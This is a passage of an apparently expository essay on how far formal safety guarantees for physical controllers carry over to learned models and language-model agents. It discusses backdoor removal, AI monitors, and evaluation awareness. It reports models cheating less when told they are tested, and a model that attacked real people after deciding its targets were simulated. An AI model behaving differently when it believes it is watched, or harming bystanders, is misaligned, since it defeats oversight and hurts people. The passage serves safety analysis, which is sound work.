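*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a backdoor can also sometimes be removed without being detected. Suppose an attacker has planted a fault in the one-unit network for the tank, whose correct flow at level x is 4 − 0.4x. The fault is at exactly x = 9, where the correct flow is 0.4. Instead of evaluating the network at 9, the engineers pick a random number r and average the network's outputs at 9 + r and 9 − r. With r = 0.7, the outputs are 0.12 and 0.68, which average to 0.4. The attacker cannot prepare for this without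 knowing r. If the network is wrong on at most 1% of the levels from which each query is drawn, the average is wrong at most 2% of the time.

The method works because the engineers know that the correct flows lie on a straight line. They have replaced an assumption about the network with one about the correct answers, which even an attacker who controls the network does not control.

### A correct answer has no sensor bound

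Most learned models lack such knowledge about the correct answers. The tank's controller only has to be right for levels within Δ of the reading. When a learned model faces a new question, the candidates are all the answers given by rules that fit the training data. If any rule is possible, every answer is a candidate, because two rules can agree on all the training examples and differ on the new question. No learning method can tell from the data which rule is correct.

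A limit on how fast the correct answer can change with the input would restore a bound. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed, and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Up to a speed of 40 metres per second, each additional metre per second adds at most 8 metres to the stopping distance. If a training example gives a distance of 40 metres at 20 metres per second, the true distance at 21 metres per second, which is 44.1 metres, must lie between 32 and 48 metres. This interval works like a Δ of 8 metres, and training examples at closer speeds would shrink it.

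The limit of 8 comes from physics, and language has no comparable limit. "The tenant may sublet" and "the tenant may not sublet" differ by one word but give opposite answers to a question about subletting. For the skin-lesion classifier, λ is also unknown without diagnoses from the second hospital.

Some outputs don't need such a bound because a program can check them directly. If a language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, however unusual the problem is and however the model arrived at the proof. The checker is a sound monitor of the output itself. A property monitor on a car detects a violation too late to prevent it, but a proof checker can reject an invalid proof before it does any harm. Legal advice and medical diagnoses have no such checker.

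### When outputs change the next inputs

An error rate doesn't carry over from one step to the next as J does in the tank. The rate holds for inputs from a stated distribution, and the model's own output may move the next input outside that distribution. This happened with the tank's camera, because the controller changed which levels the camera recorded. Language models that work as agents constantly affect their own inputs. An agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and continues from there, so most of what it reads soon depends on its own earlier work.

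A short calculation shows how much can go wrong. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps as long as everything before was correct, and after one error it may get every remaining step wrong. A first error at step t of T then spoils at most T − t + 1 steps. Since the first error occurs at any given step with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

```
ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2
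```

For ε = 1% and 20 steps, this is 2.1 wrong steps, compared with 0.2 if errors did not affect later steps. For 100 steps it is about 50, compared with 1. These are worst-case figures. A model that corrects its mistakes will do much better, but the single-step error rate doesn't establish that a model does this.

Induction works again where someone can state an invariant. For a coding agent, J might be "no file outside the project folder has changed". The operating system supplies the transition law, and a monitor that rejects every command to write elsewhere preserves J for any number of steps, whichever model issues the commands. This certificate is as strong as the tank's if the system enforces its permissions correctly, but it does not certify that the code inside the folder works.

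For less tangible properties, developers commonly use another language model as the monitor. It reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Such a monitor can catch many problems, but it is also a learned model, and the only assurance for its verdicts is an average error rate.

### When stopping is not safe

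Draining the tank keeps it safe if draining starts in any state where J holds. The usual fallback for a language model is to refuse or stop, and whether that is safe depends on the situation. Refusing is harmless when the request is for a poem but may hurt someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack. An agent moving customer records between databases can lose some of them if it stops after deleting them from one and before copying them to the other.

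Engineers can sometimes build the missing fallback. A database can treat the whole move as one transaction and undo it if anything fails, which meets the condition in Mitsch and Platzer's Theorem 1 that a rejected action has no lasting effect. The agent cannot undo an email it has sent, so a monitor has to check the email before it is sent.

Another option is to hand the case to a person, which works well when there are few cases. A service that handles a million requests a day and raises an alarm on 2% of them refers 20,000 cases a day. If each reviewer can handle 200 a day, the service needs 100 reviewers, and they have to be available immediately for urgent requests. Verifying this fallback would also require evidence that the reviewers' judgement is reliable.

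### The training distribution of a language model

The skin-lesion classifier at least has a well-defined training distribution, consisting of photographs and diagnoses from one hospital. For a language model, no single distribution produced both the training examples and the requests it later receives. Developers first train it to continue text from books and websites, then usually to imitate good answers, and often to earn rewards on tasks, where its own attempts determine what it trains on next. People then use it for requests that may not closely resemble any of the training examples.

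Whether requests match the training data therefore depends on what the monitor compares. If it compares topics, this month's requests may look much like last year's text. If it compares dates, every request is new and the total-variation distance between the two distributions of dates is 1, the maximum, even though the model may still answer nearly all the requests correctly. A monitor that compares every available detail would always raise an alarm, but one that compares only a few may miss a difference that affects the model's accuracy.

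A match would also establish less than it does for the classifier. Low error in the first stage of training means the model is good at predicting what people write, so it will reproduce common mistakes when the text it imitates contains them.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers therefore test the behaviour they care about and assume that the model will behave the same way in use. This assumption could fail if the model can tell tests from use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which behaviour stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

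For a model that answers single requests, the possible difference has a simple limit. Let δ be the total-variation distance between the requests in the tests and those in use. Then

```
| rate of bad answers in use − rate in the tests | ≤ δ
```

because δ limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two. If someone mixes the two kinds of request half and half, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + δ)/2. A guesser who is right 60% of the time therefore means δ is at least 0.2. A model that never gives a bad answer in the tests could then, for all the tests show, give one in 20% of real cases. If the two are perfectly distinguishable, the limit is 100%, and the test results alone establish nothing about use.

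The UK AI Security Institute found in a pre-release test that in 96% of episodes Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This alone does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, since it might do the same in real use. It also does not show whether these thoughts change what the model does.

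Recent evidence on whether learned models behave differently when told they are being tested is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called the task "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". With the line, cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Peralice calls the results tentative. The comparison used one environment and one added line, which peralice chose from an earlier post as the most telling change.

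The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may explain why peralice's opening line, which mentions behaviour as well as a benchmark, had such an effect.

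A test can make a model look better or worse than it is. If tests only made models look worse, their results could still support a cautious certificate, but nothing guarantees that tests of the next model will err in that direction. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

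A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Developers who dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model "knew" it was a test would therefore miss important evidence.

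### Physics is an approximation too

Someone could object that this comparison overstates how well the tank's model matches reality. Mitsch and Platzer write that any model of physics deviates from reality, and the highway simulator deviated from the model so often that the experimenters had to relax their monitor.

The objection is correct, but it weakens the physical guarantee without strengthening the one for learned models in general. The tank's deviation has a unit, and engineers can measure it. For example, they might find that the level rises at most 0.05 per second faster than commanded. This bound covers every state of the tank, and the proof shows what margin it requires. For a model that gives legal advice, nobody has stated a modelling assumption from which reality could deviate by a measurable amount.

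The guarantee depends on whether someone can write down a law and an invariant for the property in question. The objection does show that classifying a system as physical or learned doesn't settle this. A crowd leaving a stadium is physical, but no equation predicts it well. A chess program can be entirely learned, yet the rules of chess are an exact transition law, so a monitor can reject every illegal move with certainty. The monitor can't certify that the program won't lose, because that needs an invariant for winning positions.

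### Contracts and narrow domains

If no law covers the whole task, engineers may find one for a part of it. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, propose *contracts*, each of which states what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red, with a neural network that recognises the light. It needs two contracts:

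- For the brakes and the vehicle: if the network reports "red", the speed is zero within three seconds.
- For the network: every image within a distance r of a known image c receives the same label as c.

If c shows a red light, the two contracts together imply that the car stops for every image in that region. A verification tool can prove the network's contract for every image in the region, even unrecorded ones. During operation, a guard computes each image's distance to c and triggers a fail-safe action if the image lies outside every verified region. This guard is a sound assumption monitor, and it certifies each image individually rather than an average.

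The proof shows that the network gives the same label throughout the region. For that label to be right throughout the region, the correct answer must also be the same everywhere in it, which Păsăreanu and colleagues state as a hypothesis. This hypothesis plays the role of the sensor bound, and it is plausible for small regions. It is much easier to justify for a region defined by pixel distance from a photograph of a traffic light than for one defined by word distance from a lease.

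Small regions also cover little. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the method on networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions from five inputs, such as distance and speed. They verified 125 regions completely, and another 52 in which the networks never give one specific kind of wrong advice. One region contains all inputs within 0.28 of its centre, where the distance is the sum of the differences in the five scaled inputs. If each input ranges over an interval of length 1, the region fills at most

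```
(2 · 0.28)⁵ / (5 · 4 · 3 · 2 · 1) ≈ 0.05%
```

of the space of possible inputs, and 177 regions of the same size at most about 8%. The share of actual flights that fall inside could be higher or lower. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million inputs instead of five, so the verified regions could cover only a vanishing fraction of possible photographs, and the guard might send the car into its fail-safe mode most of the time.

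Within the verified regions, contracts restore a guarantee for every input and connect it to a proof about the rest of the system, but they don't supply the fail-safe action. Păsăreanu and colleagues also note that engineers can replace the proof for a difficult component with tests, but the guarantee for that component is then only empirical, which makes the guarantee for the whole system empirical too.

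Restricting a system's operating conditions can provide the fallback. For example, a driverless shuttle might keep to one fixed route, run only by day and travel at no more than 5 metres per second. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops within 2.5 metres, so full braking is nearly always safe and its sensors have to be reliable only over a short distance. A monitor can check the speed, route and time of day, but it can't check whether something unfamiliar will appear on the road, so the perception network still needs an error bound from another source.

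### Building the missing world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the missing law for much broader tasks. Its framework has three parts: a *world model* that describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that, under the world model, proves that the outputs meet the specification or at least bounds the probability of harm. Mitsch and Platzer's method has the same structure, with the hybrid program as the world model and "the tank never overflows" as the specification.

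A successful world model would supply the transition law, and the verifier could then prove that each step is safe and combine these proofs to cover a whole run. The world model would still have to include bounds on hidden quantities, and somebody would have to verify a fallback for cases where the monitor detects an error in the world model.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to the model, and that nobody can model a human body or a society, or measure its present state, precisely enough for strong guarantees against the dangers that worry people most. Supporters can answer that a world model need not be precise if it is cautious. The tank's model, for example, predicts only that the sensor reading will be within Δ. But caution has a drawback, as it did for the contraction-safe controller. If a world model allowed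 for every way a reader might react to an email, the AI system would probably be unable to send any.

Doubt about the world model also limits how low a probability of harm can be guaranteed. Suppose the verifier proves that an action causes harm with a probability of at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong about this action. The guaranteed bound is then about 1%, ten thousand times the proved one, and more proof would not reduce it.

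Proof is the part that has advanced fastest. Kelly and colleagues' list of recent gains by AI models includes a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge reported in 2026. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This progress should make it much easier to verify a large program or a complicated controller. But a theorem about prime numbers does not depend on a sensor bound or on a premise about how brakes behave on a wet road, so the progress helps the verifier far more than the world model.

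Work on world models has been less ambitious and stays close to physical systems. The adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues learns two parameters in a train's equation of motion, but engineers wrote the equation. A similar shield for an assistant that writes emails would need equations describing how the recipients behave, and a monitor could check those equations only against the recipients' replies.
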